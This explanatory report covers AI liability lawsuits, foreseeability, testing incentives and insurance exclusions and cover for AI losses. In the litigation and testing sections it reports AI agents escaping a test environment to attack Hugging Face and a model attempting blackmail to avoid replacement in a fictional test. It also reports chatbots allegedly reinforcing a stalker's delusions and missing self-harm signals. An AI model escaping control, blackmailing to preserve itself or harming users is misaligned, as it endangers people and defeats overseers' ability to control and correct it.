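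In several recent complaints, plaintiffs try to prove foreseeability with the defendants' own words. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

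The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes executives' warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Google DeepMind has published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Anthropic warned in a document for its share offering that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite.

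These statements are good evidence that the companies took catastrophic risk seriously, but weak evidence that they could have foreseen a particular accident, because a forecast of disaster does not identify which system will fail, how, or what would prevent it. The suit seeks an injunction rather than damages, so the court may not have to decide whether any particular injury was foreseeable. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* reported lawyers' doubts that anyone can sue to prevent such a catastrophe.

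The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, "entirely foreseeable". Hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. It also alleges that the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

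If the state can prove these allegations, the earlier escapes will matter more than any executive's prediction, because they involved the same type of system doing the same type of thing, and OpenAI could have responded by stopping the tests or strengthening the barriers. The 80 incidents may include minor ones and ones that happened after the attack, so their dates and details would show more about what OpenAI knew in July than the total does.

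Florida has sued OpenAI, asking a court to find that ChatGPT's marketing and distribution are a public nuisance and that OpenAI breached a duty of care to consumers, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

Private plaintiffs sometimes have evidence about a particular user. In Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman sued over a stalker whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that she sent OpenAI an abuse notice. The company allegedly called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. If she is right, OpenAI had been warned about this user and did not have to predict which of its many users might be dangerous.

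The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. Their claims include negligence and strict liability for defective design, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. OpenAI has denied responsibility, arguing among other things that any harm resulted from his misuse or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The claim that his use was unforeseeable is difficult to reconcile with a filter built to detect such messages. But the flags do not prove that anyone at OpenAI read the messages, or that a different response would have saved him, so evidence on causation, which AB 316 still allows, could decide the case.

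A company's safety promises can also create duties. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on a protective task and does it carelessly. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Negligence AI can courts keep up* warns that plaintiffs may present a company's internal AI policies as the standard of care it should have met. A company that promises human review of every flagged conversation should therefore hire enough reviewers.

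### How hindsight affects judgments

Courts are supposed to judge what was foreseeable when the defendant acted, but people find that hard once they know what happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Their participants considered whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge during the winter and raise it if a flood threatened. One group decided as if at an administrative hearing held before any flood. A second group learned that a flood had damaged a riverside property and decided, as if at a trial, whether the city had been negligent. Both groups received parallel evidence and were supposed to require the precaution if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%.

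In the first group, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. The second group also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability. A third group received the trial materials with an instruction to beware of hindsight and imagine other ways events could have turned out. The instruction made almost no difference, and 56% of that group found the city negligent.

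The experiment involved one invented flood, so the size of the gap may not be the same for AI. But the problem could be worse for AI developers, because safety tests produce long lists of possible failures. A developer has to decide which of several hundred findings deserve attention, and after an accident a lawyer can show the jury the finding that described it.

Mock-juror research on AI has mostly been about doctors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient if no AI was involved, 73% if an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50% if the AI had missed it too. Participants were more lenient if they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

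The study did not cover the AI's developer, but it suggests how jurors might treat an ignored test result. A warning on file makes the defendant look worse, though evidence of how often such warnings are false can partly offset this effect. Companies therefore have a reason to record why they decided not to act on a finding.

### Whether testing increases liability

Developers have some reason to fear that their own test results will be used against them in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a burned passenger's lawyers showed that Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness of the Pinto's fuel tank before the car went on sale. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

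The system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the report Anthropic issued with the model, described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model learned that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic could hardly claim afterwards that blackmail by a model under similar conditions was unforeseeable, and neither could a business that gave the model access to its email without reading the card. However, the test was artificial, and the figure does not show how often the model would attempt blackmail in an ordinary office.

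A published result can also affect companies that did not run the test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability law also treats a seller as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. Once one developer has publicised a dangerous behaviour, a competitor that never tested for it may have no better defence than if it had found the behaviour itself.

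Industry practice also affects developers' liability. A report on American tort law, reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2024), warns that developers who neglect the industry's leading safety practices may substantially increase their liability. An essay in Noema argues that a developer that completes all the standard tests before release is unlikely to be liable if someone later defeats its safeguards, even if its engineers doubted that the safeguards would hold. That may be too generous to developers who knew of a cheap fix. Judge Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole industry can be negligent if it has been slow to adopt an available precaution, in that case radios on tugboats.

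A developer's fear that testing will increase its liability is most justified for tests that go beyond common practice. Suppose a $50,000 test has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause $2 million of harm, and the developer could fix the fault for $100,000. Skipping the test is negligent under Hand's formula, because the test and the expected cost of the fix total $60,000, less than the $200,000 of expected harm they avoid. But the victim has to know that such a test existed and prove that it would have found the fault. If the developer doubts that anyone could do so, it can save an expected $60,000 by not testing. If it runs the test and finds the fault, it must pay for the fix or face a claim that is much easier to prove.

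Strict liability largely removes this incentive not to look for risks, since the developer would be liable for the harm whether or not it had looked. The EU's state-of-knowledge defence does not restore the incentive, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered. In a negligence system, regulators can reduce the problem by requiring tests or disclosure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

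Evidence rules offer companies limited protection. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. The rule does not cover tests from before the accident, and in California it does not apply to strict liability claims. Companies may try to keep test results secret by having lawyers commission the work, as some do after cyberattacks, but secrecy also makes the results harder for engineers to use.

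Most businesses that deploy AI are better off testing it. The wholesaler could run its agent on 500 past orders and compare the labels with the recipes in a day or two. If it found two errors and added a human check, it would have good evidence of care even if a third error later got through. If it found the errors and did nothing, the shopper's lawyer would show the results to the jury. If it never ran the test, the lawyer could run it on the same orders and ask why the wholesaler had not.

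## AI exclusions in liability policies since 2025

Since 2025, American insurers have introduced exclusions for losses caused by AI, which apply however careful the policyholder was and whether or not anyone could have foreseen the failure. The exclusions remove silent AI cover, which older policies provided by not mentioning AI. If a food wholesaler's AI agent causes a shopper's injury, the wholesaler will have a better defence in court if it can show that it tested the agent, but it may still have no insurance for the injury.

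### The standard exclusions for general liability

In July 2025 ISO, part of the data company Verisk, published optional exclusions that insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. Three of them, reproduced in PropertyCasualty360 (2025), remove general liability cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI, with no further test, but they apply to different types of claim.

| Form | Policy it amends | Claims it excludes |
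|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | CGL | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for goods already sold and work already finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. An insurer concerned about chatbots defaming people, but not about physical accidents, can use CG 40 48 and leave the rest of the policy unchanged. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* and Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describe CG 40 47 as also excluding harm "attributable to" generative AI, but the form does not contain those words.

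Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a machine-based system or model that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code. Verisk took this definition from those used by government bodies and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from Big “I”, an association of American insurance agents.

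The definition depends on what a system can do, so a language model would count even if the policyholder used it only to sort invoices. The word "responses" might also extend the exclusion beyond what most people call generative AI. If a program forecasts demand from sales data, for example, an insurer could argue that the forecast is a response. A policyholder would reply that "generative" must rule out some software, most obviously ordinary forecasting programs.

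PropertyCasualty360 says the exclusions clarify that general liability policies never contemplated AI risks, but adds that attaching one will generally reduce coverage. The second statement is more accurate, because a policy that covers accidents covers them whatever tool was involved. The difference could affect a claim. In *Morton*, the pollution case, insurers had similarly described an exclusion to regulators as a clarification, and New Jersey's highest court held that against them. A policyholder with an AI exclusion therefore has reason to find out how its insurer described the form to the state.

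### Broader exclusions from individual insurers

The insurer W.R. Berkley has written what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for three specialist types of policy. Directors' and officers' (D&O) policies cover claims against a company's leaders, errors and omissions (E&O) policies cover mistakes in professional services, and fiduciary policies cover people who manage employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the exclusion in full.

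The exclusion removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", so it applies even if the AI is not the policyholder's own. Its long list of examples includes inadequate staff training on AI and promises made by a chatbot. An airline with this exclusion in its E&O policy would therefore have no cover for a claim like Jake Moffatt's. The exclusion also applies when a regulator demands that a company assess its AI risks.

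Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". It closely follows a definition the OECD adopted in 2023 to help governments write AI policy. A definition broad enough for regulating a whole field can be far too wide for an insurance policy. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a law firm's commentary, notes that Berkley's definition could include machine assistance that companies used for years before ChatGPT.

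Hamilton Insurance Group has used an exclusion that applies only to generative AI and lists ChatGPT and Midjourney among its examples. It excludes claims "in any way involving" the technology. The exclusion applies to fewer kinds of software than Berkley's but requires a weaker connection between the software and the claim.

AIG and Great American also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions in 2025, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarises in *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. By April 2026, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents. Chubb has been more selective than Berkley, agreeing to cover certain AI incidents but excluding events that could cause widespread, simultaneous harm, according to My Construction Expert.

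### How many policies contain an exclusion

Nobody has published a reliable count of the policies that contain an AI exclusion. Trades Coverage, a licensed seller of insurance, searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia. It had found none in mid-2025. The figure that insurance journalists cite most often, 2,369, is the number of these regulatory records that were already in force. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes them as "state-level records", which apparently means that an exclusion is counted once for each state where an insurer files it.

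American insurers generally have to file a policy form with a state's regulator before they use it there. If each form is counted once per state, an insurer that filed three forms in 40 states would create 120 records, even if it never attached an exclusion to any policy. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer may use only for high-risk customers or not at all. Some states also let a form take effect automatically if the regulator does not object in time, so insurers have a reason to file early.

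The count could also miss exclusions in use, because surplus lines insurers, which take risks that ordinary insurers decline, usually do not have to file their forms. Some of them adopted AI exclusions before ISO did. The count therefore shows that many insurers want the option of excluding AI, but it does not establish a minimum or maximum number of businesses that have lost cover.

The trade press has sometimes confused filings with policies. In September 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cited the 2,369 records as evidence of rapid adoption. Two days later, the same magazine published *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), which described most insurers as silent on AI. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management (2026) in July that he did not know how many insurers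 were adopting them.

State regulators have raised few objections. Insuraviews, which analyses filings, found in spring 2026 that states had approved about 41% of generative AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1%, for reasons that included overly broad wording and missing definitions. The Information reported that regulators approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The two figures cover different insurers, and many of the filings Insuraviews counted were probably still awaiting a decision.

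Insuraviews also found that about 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the limit of the policy beneath them. A business can therefore be fully covered for a small AI claim but only partly covered for a large one. If the shopper's injury cost $2 million, the wholesaler's ordinary policy might pay its $1 million limit, but the wholesaler would have to pay the other $1 million if its excess policy had an AI exclusion.

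### Why insurers want the exclusions

Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* attributes requests for AI exclusions by AIG, Berkley and Great American to concern about correlated losses. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would likely increase.

Correlated loss is a good reason for Chubb's exclusion but only a partial reason for ISO's, CG 40 47. The ISO exclusion has no minimum loss like the $25 million threshold in the terrorism exclusions that followed September 2001, so it could exclude an injury from one mislabelled jar. An exclusion this broad would make sense for an insurer that feared one model's errors would cause claims across its whole portfolio and could not tell in advance which claims would be linked. But a limit on the total payable for one model's failure would address that fear more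 precisely.

Insurers also have little data on AI losses, as Lyons notes. They can't easily estimate how often an agent will mislabel a jar, but they can estimate the size of the loss much better because they have decades of experience with allergen claims. An underwriter could respond by charging more, setting a low limit or asking how the wholesaler supervises the agent. Lack of data is a stronger reason to exclude systems that act in new ways or could do harm on an unprecedented scale.

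Lawsuits involving AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Carrier Management. The figures came from Testudo, which sells AI insurance. Such a large increase implies a small starting number. The two largest categories were patent claims, at about 12%, and copyright claims, at about 11%. Few of the cases concerned physical injuries, so the figures help explain CG 40 48 more than CG 40 47. However, lawsuits over chatbots and suicide show that AI can contribute to very serious harm.

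Lam argues, more practically, that without an exclusion, an underwriter who is uneasy about AI might refuse to insure the business at all. The wholesaler would rather have a policy that covers forklift accidents but not its ordering agent than have no policy. But this argument justifies an exclusion only for customers that insurers would otherwise turn away, and insurers that apply one to everybody will lose some customers to competitors that don't.

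Some in the industry think a general exclusion would be a mistake. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for a more nuanced approach. Marsh's clients are the policyholders who would lose cover. Chubb would pay the claims, but its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, believes insurers can handle AI as they have handled earlier emerging risks, according to *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (Hemenway, 2026). Insurers have historically responded to those risks with exclusions as well as new cover.

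### British insurers that name AI as covered

Several British insurers have instead started to write AI into their policies. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* contrasts their move to affirmative cover across major commercial lines with American insurers' focus on exclusions. In September 2026 the Lloyd's insurer Beazley introduced what it called a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related attacks for its cyber policy (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026). A few days later CFC, another London specialist, added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026). CFC's chief underwriting officer had argued that month against excluding AI (Line, *CFC CUO on why excluding AI is not an option*, 2026).

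The two British endorsements concern cyberattacks and intellectual property, whereas CG 40 47 concerns ordinary accidents. Neither endorsement would therefore help with a claim over a mislabelled jar. Cyber insurers in the United States have also confirmed that they cover AI-enabled fraud, so the two countries differ less than they first appear to.

Fenwick warns that affirmative endorsements, which name AI in a policy, can also reduce cover. If an endorsement lists three types of AI loss, the insurer may argue that a fourth is not covered, even though the old wording might have covered it. The safest wording for a policyholder confirms that AI does not affect existing cover, without trying to list every type of AI loss.

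### How far "arising out of" reaches

No court appears to have ruled on an AI exclusion as of early December 2026. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Carrier Management in July that there was still no leading case and expected the first disputes to concern D&O and E&O policies. For now, the best guide is how courts have read the same words in other exclusions.

The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that courts interpret "arising out of" broadly, as requiring only a causal connection. In *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court explained that the phrase requires but-for causation (the harm would not have happened without the excluded cause) but not proximate causation. Courts usually consider foreseeability when they assess proximate cause, so a court that followed the Texas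 reading would have no reason to ask whether anyone could have predicted an AI's mistake. The insurer would need to prove only that the mistake was a but-for cause of the harm.

Taken literally, though, a but-for test would exclude accidents that have little to do with AI. Suppose a builder wins a job with a bid written by a chatbot, then drops a hammer on a passer-by. Without the chatbot, the builder would not have been on the site. Few judges would apply an AI exclusion to that claim, and Policyholder Pulse notes that courts have refused to treat "arising out of" as an automatic bar to coverage when the connection is remote.

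A small use of AI can still be the main cause of an accident. If a chatbot miscalculates the load on one beam and a roof collapses, ISO's CG 40 47 probably applies even if people did all the other work. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage gives a similar warning about contractors who use AI for a single estimate or design decision, though he assumes that the AI's work contributed to the claim. Using AI to correct the spelling on an invoice would not contribute to a roof collapse, so it should not trigger CG 40 47, but an insurer with Hamilton's wording might argue that the claim "involved" AI. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* advises policyholders to negotiate the removal of such wording and to ask for an exception for incidental use.

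### Mixed causes and negligent supervision

Many AI accidents will also have a human cause. Chubb suggests that policyholders ask their brokers whether exclusions apply even if AI is only part of the cause. American courts disagree about how to treat losses that have both covered and excluded causes.

In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down his pistol's trigger to make it fire more easily. While he was hunting rabbits from his car, he drove off the road and hit a bump, and the pistol fired and paralysed a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle. The California Supreme Court held that the policy still covered him, because filing the trigger was negligent whether or not he was driving.

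The wholesaler could rely on *Partridge* if its staff had made a separate mistake, such as ignoring an email in which the producer warned about cashews. The wholesaler would find this harder if its staff had simply failed to check the agent's work, because that failure was dangerous only if the agent made an error.

Insurers can try to rule out this argument with anti-concurrent wording, which applies an exclusion regardless of what else contributed to the loss. Zurich's war exclusion in the Mondelez dispute contained such wording, but the ISO and Berkley AI exclusions lack it, so policyholders can argue that the ordinary rules on mixed causes apply.

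The wholesaler could also point to an assault exclusion that ISO released in the same set of forms as CG 40 47. The assault exclusion expressly applies to negligence in hiring, training and supervising the attacker. CG 40 47 does not mention negligent supervision of AI, so the wholesaler could argue that ISO did not mean to exclude it. Berkley's exclusion lists deficient AI policies and training, which leaves much less room for this argument.

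New York courts would probably reject it even under the ISO form. In *Mount Vernon Fire v. Creative Housing* (1996), the state's highest court applied an assault exclusion to a claim that a landlord's poor security had allowed an assault, because the victim would have had no claim without the assault. By the same reasoning, the shopper would have no claim about poor supervision if the agent had printed the right label.

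### Ambiguity and reasonable expectations

Courts resolve ambiguity in an exclusion against the insurer, but broad wording is not always ambiguous. An agent built on a language model clearly meets ISO's definition, so rules of interpretation are unlikely to help the policyholder. The ambiguity rule helps more in uncertain cases, such as a forecasting program that produces only numbers or AI that belongs to a supplier. Courts have occasionally gone further and narrowed an exclusion to fit its purpose, as in *Koloms*, the furnace case.

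Policyholder Pulse also argues that an exclusion must not "swallow" the cover a business has paid for. According to Big "I", Bain & Company found that 95% of American companies use generative AI. In a few years, almost any claim might have some connection to it. For now, the argument is weak for the wholesaler, whose policy still covers delivery accidents, falls and spoiled stock in other people's warehouses. It would be much stronger for a company that sells only an AI service.

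Some states also protect a policyholder's reasonable expectations, even when fairly clear small print contradicts them. Insurers will answer that nobody could overlook these forms. The heading of CG 40 48, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), is a notice in capital letters that the endorsement changes the policy and that the customer should read it. This argument is weaker if the insurer added the form at renewal among dozens of others and never mentioned it.

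A policyholder may find it easier to establish the insurer's duty to defend. An American liability insurer generally has to pay for the defence of a whole lawsuit if any part of it might fall within the policy, and in many states it has to decide this by comparing the complaint with the policy. The shopper can sue over undeclared cashews without mentioning AI. Her lawyer has good reason to leave AI out of the complaint, because an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay. The insurer might then have to defend the wholesaler for a year or two before anyone established what the agent had done, though it could still refuse to pay the damages.

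### The curry sauce under three wordings

If the wholesaler's CGL policy contains only CG 40 48, the form does not affect the shopper's claim, because it does not exclude bodily injury. The table compares CG 40 47 with the Hamilton and Berkley wordings, as if an insurer had attached each to the same CGL policy. Berkley did not write its exclusion for CGL policies, so the last column is hypothetical.

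| Cause of the wrong label | ISO CG 40 47 | Hamilton | Berkley |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes producers and reuses the old label | Probably excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A buyer makes both mistakes, and a chatbot only polishes the order email | Probably covered | Disputed | Probably covered |
| A forecasting program recommends the new producer, and staff reuse the old label | Disputed | Probably covered | Probably excluded |
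| The producer's AI leaves cashews off the ingredient list, and the wholesaler uses no AI | Disputed | Disputed | Excluded |

All three wordings would probably exclude the claim on the original facts. In the second row, the chatbot did not affect the choice of producer or the label, so the outcome depends on whether a court reads "in any way involving" literally. The forecasting program in the third row fits Berkley's definition but not Hamilton's, which covers only software that produces content in response to a user's prompts. Under the ISO form, the wholesaler could argue that a forecast is not a "response" and that the staff's own mistake was the real cause.

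The last row is the most troubling for businesses, because the wholesaler might lose its cover when a supplier uses software the wholesaler knew nothing about. Berkley's exclusion expressly applies to anyone's AI. The ISO form refers only to injury arising out of generative AI, without specifying whose. An insurer could argue that this wording includes a supplier's AI, while the wholesaler could argue that a reasonable buyer would expect the exclusion to concern only its own operations.

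None of these results depends on whether the error was foreseeable. The exclusion would apply in the same way whether the agent had made the same mistake twice in testing or had done something no AI system had done before.

### What other policies still cover

Whether the wholesaler is covered can depend on the date of the injury. CGL policies usually cover injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the victim sues years later. If the shopper ate the sauce in December 2026 and the insurer added CG 40 47 in January 2027, the older policy should still cover the injury. D&O and E&O policies are usually claims-made, meaning they cover claims brought during the policy period (Zorz, 2026, *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*). An exclusion added to one of those policies at renewal can therefore remove cover for a mistake the company made the year before, if nobody has claimed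 yet.

Fenwick considers cyber insurance still the most dependable source of cover for AI losses. Insurers mostly treat AI as a new way of committing familiar wrongs such as data theft and fraud. Maschke, Nelson and Simek's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* similarly concludes that cyber policies are not yet the main concern. But nobody attacked the wholesaler's agent, and although a cyber policy that covers accidental system failures might pay for the wholesaler's own interrupted business, it would not normally pay the shopper.

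Technology companies buy a form of E&O insurance that covers customers' losses from defective products and services. The developer of the wholesaler's model may have such a policy, though Fenwick reports that some insurers now decline to cover AI outputs under it. D&O insurance may cover a lawsuit by investors who say a company exaggerated its AI controls, unless the policy has an exclusion like Berkley's. Employment practices insurance may cover a job applicant's claim that a hiring tool discriminated, unless the insurer has excluded AI.

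One incident can involve several of these policies at once. If an AI agent leaked customer data, misled investors and gave a client bad advice, each insurer could cover its part of the loss or deny it under its own exclusion. Large companies sometimes fill such gaps through a captive, an insurer they own, but this leaves the loss within the corporate group.

Physical injury is the most serious gap, because cyber, E&O and D&O policies commonly exclude it on the assumption that commercial general liability (CGL) insurance will pay. If CG 40 47 excludes the injury from the CGL policy, the shopper's claim may fall outside every policy the wholesaler has. When ISO excluded data breaches in 2014, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance, but Rosanes reported in August 2026 that no product in the state-regulated market replaced the cover that the AI exclusions removed. That leaves businesses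 to look for specialist policies outside that market.

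## Insurance sold for AI failures and the tests it requires, 2018 to 2026

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, began selling affirmative AI cover in 2018 with a policy for a fraud-detection model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Start-ups and other insurers have since entered the market, many of them in 2025 and 2026 as AI exclusions spread. Most public information about these policies comes from their sellers, who describe the cover in more detail than the exclusions.

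### Cover for missed accuracy targets

Munich Re's aiSure insurance can pay when a model performs worse than agreed. If a software vendor guaranteed its model's accuracy to a customer and the model fell short, Munich Re would reimburse the vendor for what it owed. A business can also insure its own losses. Munich Re gives the example of a carmaker that uses AI for final quality control and ships substandard cars because the model's error rate has risen above a set threshold. The carmaker can claim for its losses without showing that anyone is legally liable.

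Munich Re examines how the developer built and updates the model, including whether the training data were representative, and then uses the model's past performance to estimate the chance of a shortfall. The premium depends on how good and how stable the model is.

The threshold limits cover to unexpected rises in a model's error rate, which satisfies the requirement of fortuity, that an insured loss be a matter of chance. Munich Re accepts that every model makes mistakes, so a policy that paid for each one would cover a routine operating cost. For example, a business can plan for an inspection model that normally misses 3% of defects, but not for a month in which it misses 9%.

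Insurance that pays when a model misses an accuracy target works well for models that make many similar decisions, each of which someone can later mark right or wrong. Munich Re's *aiSure™* describes AI insurance as suited to frequent, small losses. This kind of policy works less well for rare, serious errors. If the food wholesaler's agent labelled 1,999 of 2,000 products correctly, it would meet almost any accuracy target, and a policy with only that trigger would not pay for the week the shopper spent in hospital because of the one wrong label.

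### Cover for other people's claims

Other policies pay when someone makes a claim against the business. Armilla is a Lloyd's coverholder, a company that Lloyd's insurers authorise to issue policies on their behalf. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists financial loss from model errors, claims over an agent's actions, data leaks, damage to other people's property, and regulatory investigations. In one illustrative scenario, a procurement firm's agent falls below an agreed level of order accuracy and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers. The policy covers the clients' claims for their extra costs.

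That scenario resembles the wholesaler's. Armilla's policy might pay for the supermarket's lost sales, which a commercial general liability (CGL) policy probably would not. But the list does not include bodily injury, so the wholesaler could not assume that the policy covered the shopper.

A policy from HSB, a specialist insurer in Munich Re's group, better matches her claim. HSB launched it in March 2026 for small and medium-sized businesses. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, the three types of claim that the Insurance Services Office's broadest AI exclusion, CG 40 47, removes. Jones, in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, reports that the cover is available in every state, which seems to contradict the trade press report in August that no state-regulated product replaced the excluded cover. However, insurers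 that offer the policy with HSB can approve limits only up to $100,000 on their own authority, and that amount would cover only 5% of a $2 million injury.

Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, insures against claims over AI-generated outputs, including legal costs, according to Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE*. The insurer Atrium puts the limit at $9.25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) claims a limit of $50 million in Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The figures in the table come from the sellers and their partners.

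| Seller | What triggers payment | Highest advertised limit | Assessment before cover starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, with the insurer Mosaic | The model misses an agreed accuracy target | €15 million | Munich Re reviews the model's development and past performance |
| Armilla | Claims over an AI system's errors, outputs or actions | $25 million per customer and $5 million per model | Armilla's underwriters review each system |
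| AIUC | Losses caused by a certified agent, such as wrong information given to a customer | $50 million | AIUC tests the agent, and another firm audits the vendor's controls |
| Testudo | Claims over AI-generated outputs | $9.25 million | Testudo can quote from basic facts about the model provider, the use and the business |
| HSB | Claims for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's use of AI | $100,000 if a partner insurer decides alone | The partner insurer decides |

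The Royal Gazette reports Mosaic's limit, and Armilla (2026) announced its $25 million limit in January. Testudo's assessment is the lightest of the specialists'. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Hailey Ross of S&P Global in February 2026 that Testudo could produce a quote within an hour. The company also scans American lawsuits to see which uses of AI lead to claims. That may be enough to price copyright or defamation claims, where the type of use matters most, but it is little help in judging whether one company's agent is better built than another's.

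Larger insurers have mostly added AI to policies they already sell. In April, Cowbell introduced a cyber policy that names AI incidents and has limits of up to $10 million (Cowbell, 2026). In November, it launched a separate policy for smaller businesses that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). AXA XL also covers specific AI risks (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*).

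Rooprai and Saini also found that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber wording. Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as someone gaining unauthorised access. It is uncertain whether an agent that breaks into a system without human instruction counts as an attacker under those policies.

Affirmative cover can still be tightly restricted. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that some insurers cap payouts for AI losses below the policy's overall limit, or require policyholders to disclose how they use and govern AI. A business that tells its insurer a person checks every label, and then stops checking, may therefore lose its cover rather than just pay a higher premium.

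Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May discuss another difficulty, which is that an insurer may treat the losses from an AI tool's repeated mistake as one claim or as many. Suppose an agent's error leads to 40 claims of $150,000 each, and the policy has a per-claim deductible of $100,000 and a per-claim limit of $5 million. If they count as one claim, the insurer pays $5 million. If they count separately, it pays $50,000 on each, or $2 million in total. A business with a $1,000 deductible would prefer separate claims, because the insurer would then pay almost the full $6 million.

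Even the highest coverage limits would be small compared with a leading developer's potential losses. Matthew Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### AIUC-1 and who performs its tests

AIUC links its insurance to AIUC-1, a certification it launched in 2025 for companies that sell AI agents. The certification has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to the auditing firm Schellman, AIUC first helps the vendor fix gaps, then tests the live system with adversarial scenarios to find problems such as invented answers, data leaks and unsafe actions. An independent auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard. Schellman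 was the first accredited auditor, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of the vendor's policies and operational controls.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The announcement says this confirms that the agents are robust, but it does not give the number of tests they failed, the policy's limit or its exclusions.

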